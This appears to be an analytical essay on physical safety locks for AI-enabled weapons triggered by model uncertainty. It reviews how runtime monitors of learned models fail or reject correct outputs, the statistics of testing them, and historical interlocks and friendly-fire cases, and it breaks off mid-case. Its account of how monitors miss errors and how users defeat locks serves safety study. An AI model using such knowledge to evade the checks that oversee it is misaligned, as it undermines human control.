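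Sometimes errors come from the sensor data. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of model on an aerial image of farmland that records 204 bands of light for each pixel. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in all five training runs. In one run, 83 percent of the wrong labels on the pixels that every model misclassified came from mistaking one class for another specific class. Another model using the same data would probably make the same mistake, but one using a different sensor might not.

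Buying the monitor from another supplier gives less protection than it seems to, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even across companies. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three suppliers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A buyer of locks would therefore need to ask where each model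 and its training data came from.

A monitor is most closely linked to a model when it reads the model's internal values. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. With heavy noise added to the images, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of them, and the monitor missed 94 percent of those errors. A simpler monitor that looked only at image properties such as brightness and the number of edges caught all of the errors, but it did so by rejecting every noisy image, including the 18.4 percent that the network had got right.

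### False trips against missed errors

A lock that never lets the weapon fire will catch every wrong decision to fire. If a hypothetical weapon examines 10,000 objects and makes 1,000 right fire decisions and 100 wrong ones, such a lock would stop all 100 wrong shots but also the 1,000 right ones. Testers therefore have to report missed errors and false trips, in which the lock blocks a right decision, together and at the same threshold.

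| Threshold | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Correct engagements blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 100 | 0 |
| Loose | 60 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 100 |
| Strict | 5 | 450 |

Moving from the loose setting to the medium one prevents 30 wrong attacks but blocks 80 more correct engagements, or about 2.7 for each wrong attack prevented. Moving from medium to strict prevents another 25 wrong attacks but blocks another 350 correct engagements, or 14 for each. For the ship's interceptor in the earlier example, a wrongful strike was about twice as bad as a lawful hit was good, so the loose setting is the best of the three. For the munition with a ratio of 99 to 1, the strict setting is best, and its commander has to accept losing almost half of the correct engagements.

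The runway study shows that monitors can reject many more correct outputs than errors. Without heavy noise, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 images. Dario and colleagues then combined the two monitors already described with a third that checked the aircraft's position and angle against approved limits. Undetected errors fell to 10.5 percent of all images, but the monitors also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 percent of all images.

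Most of this apparent halving of errors comes from acting less often. The monitors rejected 40.8 percent of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have left errors on about 12 percent of all images. The error rate among the images the monitors accepted was 17.7 percent, only slightly lower than the 20.2 percent for all images. However, the position monitor is meant to reject images from outside the approved conditions whether or not the network is right. The researchers conclude that the system would be available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

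### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon goes through n independent trials without a wrongful attack. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a weapon with a higher rate would produce that record less than 5 percent of the time.

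Supporting the rate of 1 in 2,000 from the first example would take 6,000 trials without a failure. A weapon that really fails once in 2,000 cases would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test. For an even chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 8,700. If the weapon fails once during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers could still support the claim but would need around 9,500 trials in total.

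Testing the lock separately is harder, because only the model's wrong decisions to fire count as trials. To show that the lock misses fewer than 5 percent of these errors, testers must see it catch 60 out of 60. If the model errs on 1 percent of objects, they need about 6,000 objects to collect 60 errors. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, testers need about 60,000. They can save time by staging hard cases, such as decoys and buses under netting, but the result then applies to errors in staged cases, which may differ from those the weapon would make in a war.

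The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames of 30 vehicles are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 trials give a bound of 3/30, or 10 percent. A related mistake is to test on data that are too similar to the training data. Faghih and colleagues found that the usual random division of their farmland image put almost half of the test pixels right next to a training pixel. When they separated the two sets properly and kept the amount of training data the same, all ten models did worse, by an average of 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some moved by as many as five places in the ranking. For the same reason, a monitor tested on other photographs of the same tanks on the same range could look much better than it is.

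Most importantly, the bound covers only conditions like those in the trials. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination, testers would need a total of 180,000 trials without a failure, and they would have to start again after any significant change to the model. A low average failure rate in testing also does not protect against an enemy who keeps using a decoy that always defeats the lock.

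Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a simulated trial can count towards the n in 3/n only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make the real weapon fail. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) argues from experience with self-driving cars that real-world tests are essential for finding hidden failures, and that relying only on simulation for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights.

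### DoD Manual 5000.101

The main US procedures for such tests are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI.

Several of its rules address the problems above. Testers must keep a set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also consider each model and the combined results of several models, as the formula for wrongful fire requires. They test the trained model inside the complete weapon and consider whether compressing the model to fit the onboard hardware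 has changed its performance. For a lock, this would mean rechecking the threshold on the compressed model.

Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the model and to poison its data. After the weapon enters service, the test organisations must support monitoring and enable timely detection of data drift, a change in the inputs that makes earlier results less relevant. The manual gives "automated alert or disengage systems" as an example of such monitoring. An uncertainty-triggered lock could count as a disengage system, but the manual does not require such a system to be a physical barrier or to respond to uncertainty.

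The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as measures for the model. For a weapon, precision is the share of its attacks that hit real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it attacks. A strict lock should raise precision and lower recall, so together they show part of the trade-off. Each programme decides what else to measure. The manual sets no calibration measure, minimum number of trials or pass mark, so a programme could follow it without ever checking whether the uncertainty signal is higher when the model is wrong. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article also points out that the procedures call for tests in degraded and failure states but do not make it standard to record how the weapon's permission to fire changes.

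Leaving the numbers open is defensible, because an interceptor and a loitering munition need different ones. But as a result, knowing that a lock was tested under Manual 5000.101 is not enough to know how often it fails.

### Testing the barrier and testing the signal

Engineers can test the barrier and its small circuit exhaustively, then repeat the tests with a jammed contact or in heat, cold and vibration. They can also run enough trials to support a failure rate below one in a million. This takes 3 million cycles without a failure, or about three and a half days on a bench that runs ten cycles per second. The engineers would spread the cycles over many units to allow for wear and differences in manufacture.

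Nobody can do the same for the uncertainty signal. At a 1 percent error rate, collecting 3 million wrong fire decisions would take 300 million objects, and there is no complete list of the objects and conditions that a weapon might meet. The methods are also a difficulty. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) notes that engineering safety standards treat learned models as black boxes. DoD's developmental testing office, in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, adds that a component's technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. So a monitor with an excellent AUROC could still prevent few wrongful attacks.

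Monitors that only check fixed rules are easier to certify, as Dario and colleagues note, so a regulator could approve a lock's geographical limits by conventional means.

One proposal for learned components is an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which reports research funded by the US military, describes the numerical part of one for an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A statistical model combined a neural network's position estimates, the aircraft's earlier movement and a detector for abnormal images to calculate the probability, at each moment, that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. When the detector flagged an image, the model no longer counted it as good evidence of position. If the probability fell too low, it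 could trigger a response.

A lock could use the same structure, with the claim "this object is a lawful target" in place of the 2 metres. Asaadi and colleagues fitted their model to simulator data in which the aircraft's true position was always known, and a real aircraft's position is easy to measure afterwards. But the people responsible for a lock may never learn what a munition destroyed, so they would have much less evidence for correcting their probabilities once the weapon was in use.

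## The record of interlocks already in use

There seem to be no field results for an uncertainty-triggered lock, so the nearest evidence comes from other safeguards that stop or override a dangerous machine. Some have worked very well, but others failed, and one killed people by activating when it should not have.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments want a nuclear weapon to explode whenever they order it to and never otherwise. These two demands conflict. Suppose a weapon has two switches in series, and each closes by mistake in 1 accident in 1,000 and closes correctly for 99.9 percent of genuine orders. If the switches fail independently, both close by mistake in one accident in a million, but a genuine order gets through 99.8 percent of the time, down from 99.9 percent with one switch.

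Safeguards are hard to make independent of one another. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The break-up pulled out rods that normally come free when a crew drops a bomb, so one bomb went through much of its normal arming sequence. Its parachute opened, and the landing produced a firing signal, which a single low-voltage switch blocked. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in a 1969 memo that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have moved that switch to "arm". The break-up could defeat most of the bomb's safeguards together because it resembled a real drop.

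Later US weapons require a signal pattern that such an accident is much less likely to produce. A sealed region called the exclusion zone encloses the parts that fire the detonators and keeps out stray electricity from lightning or broken wiring. The firing signal can enter only through strong links, rugged motor-driven switches that normally stay open. A strong link closes only when it receives a set pattern of events, for example 24 pulses of two kinds. If every pulse were random, a given pattern of that length would turn up about once in 17 million attempts (2²⁴). The pattern isn't secret, because its purpose is to prevent accidents rather than theft. Designers avoid regular or symmetrical patterns, which a damaged circuit might produce.

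One strong link responds to a signal that the crew intends to use the weapon, and another to motion that matches a real launch or drop. The two signals have different patterns, so one faulty signal should not open both links. In the B61 bomb, the motion signal doesn't reach its strong link until the correct intent signal has arrived.

A long enough fire could still destroy a strong link and let current through. Designers therefore add weak links, parts that the weapon needs to fire and that fail first in an accident. One example is a capacitor that stops working at a temperature the strong link can survive. It sits close to the strong link so that both heat up together, and by the time the strong link fails, the weapon can no longer fire.

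Permissive action links (PALs) guard against unauthorised use rather than accidents. A PAL blocks arming or launch until someone enters a code, and some versions disable the weapon after repeated wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered PALs for US nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The military had long resisted them, partly because a malfunction could disable warheads in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and nuclear safety expert, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the missiles would always be available. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had never enabled a Minuteman. Users can undermine a lock by choosing a trivial code, and they could undermine an uncertainty-triggered lock by setting its threshold so high that it never trips.

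The safety record is good, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, this supports only a chance of explosion below about 9 percent per accident. Most of the accidents also happened before strong links entered service in the late 1970s, and some of the bombs had no nuclear core installed. Since 1968 the US has required the chance to be below one in a million per accident, so confidence in meeting that requirement comes from analysis and tests of the parts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI may invalidate the assumption that nuclear systems can be tested adequately.

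A lock could use the same kind of coded signal between its threshold circuit and its barrier, and the targeting computer would not store the pattern. A short circuit or a crashed program would then be very unlikely to permit fire. But strong links are reliable partly because their designers chose a signal that nothing else resembles, whereas a lock's designers cannot choose how tanks look, so a bus may sometimes resemble one.

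### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have fainted under high acceleration, lost track of which way is up or stopped watching their altitude. According to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

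The trigger is a prediction about motion. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. This includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity and a climb.
2. It scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point in each distance band.
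3. It compares the path with this terrain profile and allows for uncertainty in both.
4. It starts the recovery at the last moment when the aircraft would still clear the ground.

The last step uses time to impact because the same height can be safe or fatal. An aircraft 300 metres above flat ground has 15 seconds before impact if it descends at 20 metres per second, but only 1.5 seconds at 200 metres per second.

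Developers had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots to accept it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The developers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the interval between when pilots stop finding an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment it would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval, which is easier if the aircraft can pull up sharply, because it can then safely wait longer.

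The designers ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the software therefore switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. A recovery based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

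In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent trials, they would support a failure rate below about 0.18 percent in the conditions tested. The system entered service on F-16s in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These figures are plausible, because the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of the kind the system is meant to prevent between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. The FAA VAIL Project claims that F-16s had no such accidents in the eight years after installation, though its page is undated and not every F-16 has the system.

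Even saves are open to dispute. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports three incidents involving F-22s, whose version of the crash-avoidance software uses a minimum height chosen by the pilot instead of a terrain map. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, based on a separate Defense Department review. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered the aircraft without further help. To call that a save, someone has to judge what the pilot would have done without the warning. To credit a weapon lock with a save, an investigator would have to judge what the munition would have hit, often without being able to inspect the object.

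Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it helps only if they are willing to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason they trusted it. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. A commander might likewise send a weapon with a lock into a town where they would not have sent one without a lock.

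Needless activations are harder to avoid on other aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, note that civilian operators often ignore or disable collision safeguards that give too many needless alerts. Their own 53-flight trial on a light aircraft had few needless activations. In a separate project, however, another version activated needlessly on more than 30 percent of flights, especially near airports. Pilots must fly towards the ground to land, so the same motion can be normal or dangerous. A safeguard that users barely notice in one setting can irritate them in another, so a lock would need its own false-trip trials for each weapon and place of use.

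### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a metal target, which produced X-rays that a filter then spread out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the high-current beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could give the patient a massive overdose.

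The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from turning on in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left much of this protection to software in the later Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six known massive overdoses, and at least three patients died of their injuries.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time. The screen showed the electron treatment, but the machine was not set up for it. Instead of the prescribed 180 rads, the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.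 A different fault caused the accident at a clinic in Yakima, Washington. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and at zero the software skipped a check of the equipment's position.

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault. A physicist in Chicago found that the fault could blow fuses and shut the machine down, but hardware interlocks prevented an overdose. This is close to a controlled comparison and is probably the best evidence for making a lock physical. The designers did not need to know about the software fault, because the interlocks responded to the machine's dangerous state, whatever its cause.

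The operators' habits also contributed. The Therac-25 often paused with an unexplained error code, and operators could usually resume treatment by pressing a single key. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped and displayed a dose that was far too low, because the huge beam had overwhelmed its sensors. The operator pressed the key, and the patient received another dose. If a lock showed only "uncertainty high" and offered a release button, its users might similarly get used to pressing it.

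### Submunitions that should have destroyed themselves

Cluster munitions scatter many small explosives called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct device to prevent this. As it fell, a ribbon unscrewed a pin, which allowed a slide to move and arm the fuze. Impact was then supposed to set off the explosive. If it didn't, a slow-burning delay started at arming was supposed to do so seconds later.

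Supporters of the M85 submunition claimed that about 1 percent or fewer would remain unexploded. After Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006, King, Dullum and Østern examined strike sites for Norwegian People's Aid. Their *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) put the failure rate at around 10 percent. Two shells of a type that carried 49 M85s each would leave about one unexploded on the ground at the claimed 1 percent rate, and about ten at the observed rate.

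The field figure is less exact than a test result because investigators had to estimate how many submunitions had fallen at each site. But counting errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tests also often used flat, firm ground, while submunitions in Lebanon landed on slopes, in soft soil and among trees. Some faults prevented both ways of exploding. If the ribbon tangled and the slide never moved, the fuze did not arm and the self-destruct delay did not start.

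The M85's safeguard depended only on a burning delay, yet it failed about ten times as often in the field as its supporters had claimed. Test-range results for an uncertainty monitor also call for caution, because its signal is sensitive to many more conditions, including light, weather, camouflage and the mix of vehicles on the road. Buyers should therefore treat the manufacturer's failure rate as provisional until independent investigators have measured it after real use.

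### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too large an angle.

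The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the active sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

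Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutoff switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crews had to diagnose a system they hadn't been told about while alarms were sounding. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail enough by hand.

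Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ too much. It also activates only once for each event and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

Unlike MCAS, which caused harm by acting, a lock works by preventing a shot, so a false trip on a loitering munition above a road usually means a missed target. The risk is closer to that of MCAS when an interceptor's lock wrongly holds fire as a missile approaches a ship. It is also closer when a lock can take over a munition's steering, because one faulty sensor could then send the munition somewhere nobody intended. Designers should give the lock no more control than it needs and ensure that no single sensor can trigger a dangerous action.

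### What a lock can borrow from these cases

| Safeguard | Trigger | Measured or inferred? | Could users disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | A coded signal must arrive before it closes | Measured | Not in normal use |
| Permissive action link | A code must be correct | Neither, since it compares numbers | A trivial code would defeat it |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path comes too close to the ground | Inferred from measured motion and a map | Yes |
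| Therac-25 software | Machine settings appear inconsistent | Measured, then interpreted by software | Operators could resume after many stops |
| M85 self-destruct | A delay burns out after arming | Measured by the burning material itself | No |
| 737 MAX safeguard | Angle to the airflow is too large | Measured by one sensor | Yes, if pilots recognised the problem |

The M85 and the 737 MAX both had simple physical triggers, but these were not enough to make their safeguards reliable. Auto GCAS has the most complicated trigger in the table and one of the best records, so relying on inference does not by itself rule out a successful lock. But Auto GCAS infers motion, which follows known physics, and the ground is neither moving nor disguised. Developers could also fly at a real mountain 1,670 times, knowing the right answer in advance. The uncertainty signal in a lock estimates whether a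 learned model has misread an image, and an enemy may be trying to cause that error.

The two systems also respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. When its sensor data is unreliable, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control, because an unnecessary manoeuvre could be fatal and most flights need no rescue. A lock intervenes because of uncertainty, so it cannot keep false trips rare by staying out of uncertain cases, as Auto GCAS does. In the previous section's example, the medium threshold stopped 70 wrong attacks and 100 correct ones, so about 59 percent of the trips were false, a rate at which pilots would probably switch off a collision safeguard.

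A lock can still intervene late, as Auto GCAS does. A guided munition could keep approaching a doubtful target unarmed until the last moment when it can safely turn away. Waiting that long would leave less margin for a steering fault, so the lock would have to calculate the turning point as conservatively as that system calculates a recovery.

A lock's users also have different incentives from pilots with Auto GCAS. A pilot who tolerates an occasional needless recovery does so for a system that may save his own life. A lock's false trips hinder the weapon's users, while many of the people it protects are civilians on the other side of the front. The users will remember a tank that escaped because the lock refused a shot, but they may never learn that another refused shot would have hit a bus. PALs had a similar problem, because commanders bore the risk of a malfunction to prevent a war they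 did not expect to start. A lock's users therefore have a stronger motive than fighter pilots to disable it, and if they alone set the nuisance budget, the lock would probably let the weapon fire too often. This strengthens the case for recording every override and for the hardware limit on the threshold described earlier.

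## Wrong engagements by automated weapons

Official inquiries and reporters have reconstructed several attacks in which an automated weapon hit the wrong target, and a few cases in which a weapon did not fire and people died. Four questions apply to each case: what the system perceived, whether an uncertainty signal would probably have been high, whether a physical stop could have acted in time, and what the consequences of stopping would have been. In most of these cases people took part in the decision to fire, so the weapons were automated rather than autonomous. The cases are still useful because those people relied on what sensors and software showed them.

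### An airliner that the radar tracked correctly

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with missile control, tracked the Airbus correctly. Navy investigators later found from the recorded data that the aircraft had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members had told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and speeding up.

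The flight had left an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and nobody on board answered the ship's radio warnings. One operator reported a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft on the runway. According to a later explanation, Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the other aircraft's altitude. If that explanation is right, the mistake resembles the earlier example of a tracker that jumps from a tank to a bus.

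Aegis did not misidentify the airliner, so a lock that measured only a targeting model's uncertainty would not have triggered. The lock would have needed a monitor that independently estimated what the aircraft was from its altitude, speed and transponder code, then compared the result with the crew's claim. It would probably have found a serious mismatch, since a fighter on an attack run seldom climbs steadily while sending a civilian code.

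A barrier in the launch circuit would have had time to act. The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, when the airliner was roughly 10 nautical miles away. At 380 knots, it needed another minute and a half to reach the ship. Waiting would have carried little risk if the aircraft had been a fighter with bombs, but it would have been dangerous if the fighter had carried an anti-ship missile. The crew also knew that the crew of another US ship had held fire the year before, and 37 sailors on that ship had died.

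### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

According to the more detailed inquiry, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer a coded radio query. Friendly aircraft answer the query with a device called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. As the aircraft began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The profile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the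 world, and the inquiry thought it should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado met every criterion, so a monitor that measured only how well it fitted the profile would have allowed the shot, though one that also counted missing information might have blocked it. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry judged that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

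Silence was also weaker evidence than the system's design implied. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. If 5 percent of friendly aircraft failed to answer, silence would be 20 times as likely from a missile, which never answers, as from a friendly aircraft. The board counted 9 ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one missile for every 4,600 flights. Under the earlier assumptions for a ship's interceptor, the odds that the target is a missile must be about 2 to 1 before firing is justified. The evidence would therefore have to favour a missile by about 9,000 to 1. Silence supplies a factor of 20, so the flight profile would have to supply a factor of 450, and a very broad profile is unlikely to do that. The calculation is rough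 because it treats each sortie as one radar track and uses ballistic missiles to represent all missiles.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A lock that held fire and kept checking could have provided that delay. But waiting would have endangered the battery if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, which would have been heading for its radar. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command accepted that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence.

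The F/A-18 case is much less encouraging. According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile on 2 April 2003 and notified the air defence command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. A monitor that measured disagreement between the batteries would have given a low reading, because they agreed. The second report seemed to confirm the first independently, but it came from the same kind of radar and software, which made this a common-cause failure.

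The summary omits how anyone confused a jet with a faster missile, so readers cannot tell whether a monitor using other evidence would have caught the error. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a different account of the launch, in which the order was only to make the launchers ready and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode. If so, a barrier that required separate permission could have stopped the missiles even without a good uncertainty signal.

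### The nine missiles that Patriot stopped

Patriot is the only one of these systems with a useful public count of right and wrong engagements from a single campaign. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an Army researcher who studied the shootdowns, counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were attacks on friendly aircraft.

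On average, 82 percent of the shots were right, above the 66 percent the earlier interceptor needed. This average does not reflect the difference between a ballistic missile on a clear trajectory and a Tornado descending to land.

A lock that stopped both wrong shots might still have increased total deaths if it had also stopped one of the nine correct ones. The Defense Science Board reports that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, but a missile that Patriot failed to stop in 1991 killed 28 people. Nine engagements are far too few to show that a lock would have had a low enough false-trip rate.

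The Army also knew about the problem beforehand. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had found that Patriot could misclassify targets, but that software upgrades did not fully fix this and the findings did not reach operator training. Crews instead learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes an Army briefing that likewise reported that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises, and recommended running the system manually. Developers could have used those test results to set a threshold for a lock, but the Army left a known fault out of its training and might also have ignored what the results implied for a lock.

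### The same mistake at sea in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles. Task & Purpose reports that the ship fired at both, destroying one after its crew ejected and narrowly missing the other. The ship tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

By then, the ship's IFF had malfunctioned, the radar of an early-warning aircraft had a fault, and a helicopter landing had reduced the coverage of the ship's own radar (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The watch was also changing. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the crew on duty did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

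A monitor is better suited to checking whether the IFF is responding to test queries and whether a data link is live than to judging the shape of a radar track. A simple circuit can do both checks, and engineers could test that circuit thoroughly. The crew might have held fire long enough to recognise the jets if they had received a clear warning or if the launchers had required another confirmation.

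The IFF faults affected every track, not just the friendly ones. A lock that tripped whenever IFF was unreliable would also have blocked shots at real missiles, which were a serious danger. The Houthis had already responded to the strikes before the shootdown. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command, the carrier Truman, which the Gettysburg was escorting, manoeuvred so hard to avoid a ballistic missile four months later that it lost a jet from its hangar. A ship with a tripped lock would have needed another defence or a very quick decision by someone with better information.

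### A gun that needed a mechanical stop

In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of control and fired along its own line of guns, killing nine soldiers. The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small pin that sheared in the mechanism for switching between hand and motor control. Early reports had suggested that the computer might be at fault.

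The gun had not identified anyone as a target, so a monitor would have had no classification to check for uncertainty. A lock that prevents firing until a monitor approves a target might have blocked the burst. But a crew operating the gun by hand would probably have had to bypass that lock to practise.

A limit on the gun's direction would have been much more useful. The inquiry reportedly put the burst at 15 to 20 rounds. The gun's two barrels each fire about 550 rounds a minute, so the burst would have lasted about a second, too short for anyone to react. A switch that breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrels leave a permitted arc acts immediately, and warships have long used such switches to avoid shooting their own superstructure. On a training range, stopping the gun would have done no harm. Lohatla is therefore evidence for hardware stops, but not for using uncertainty to trigger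 them.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The case closest to an autonomous weapon is also the hardest to verify. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported that Russia was deploying an AI-enabled Molniya in large numbers in the region.

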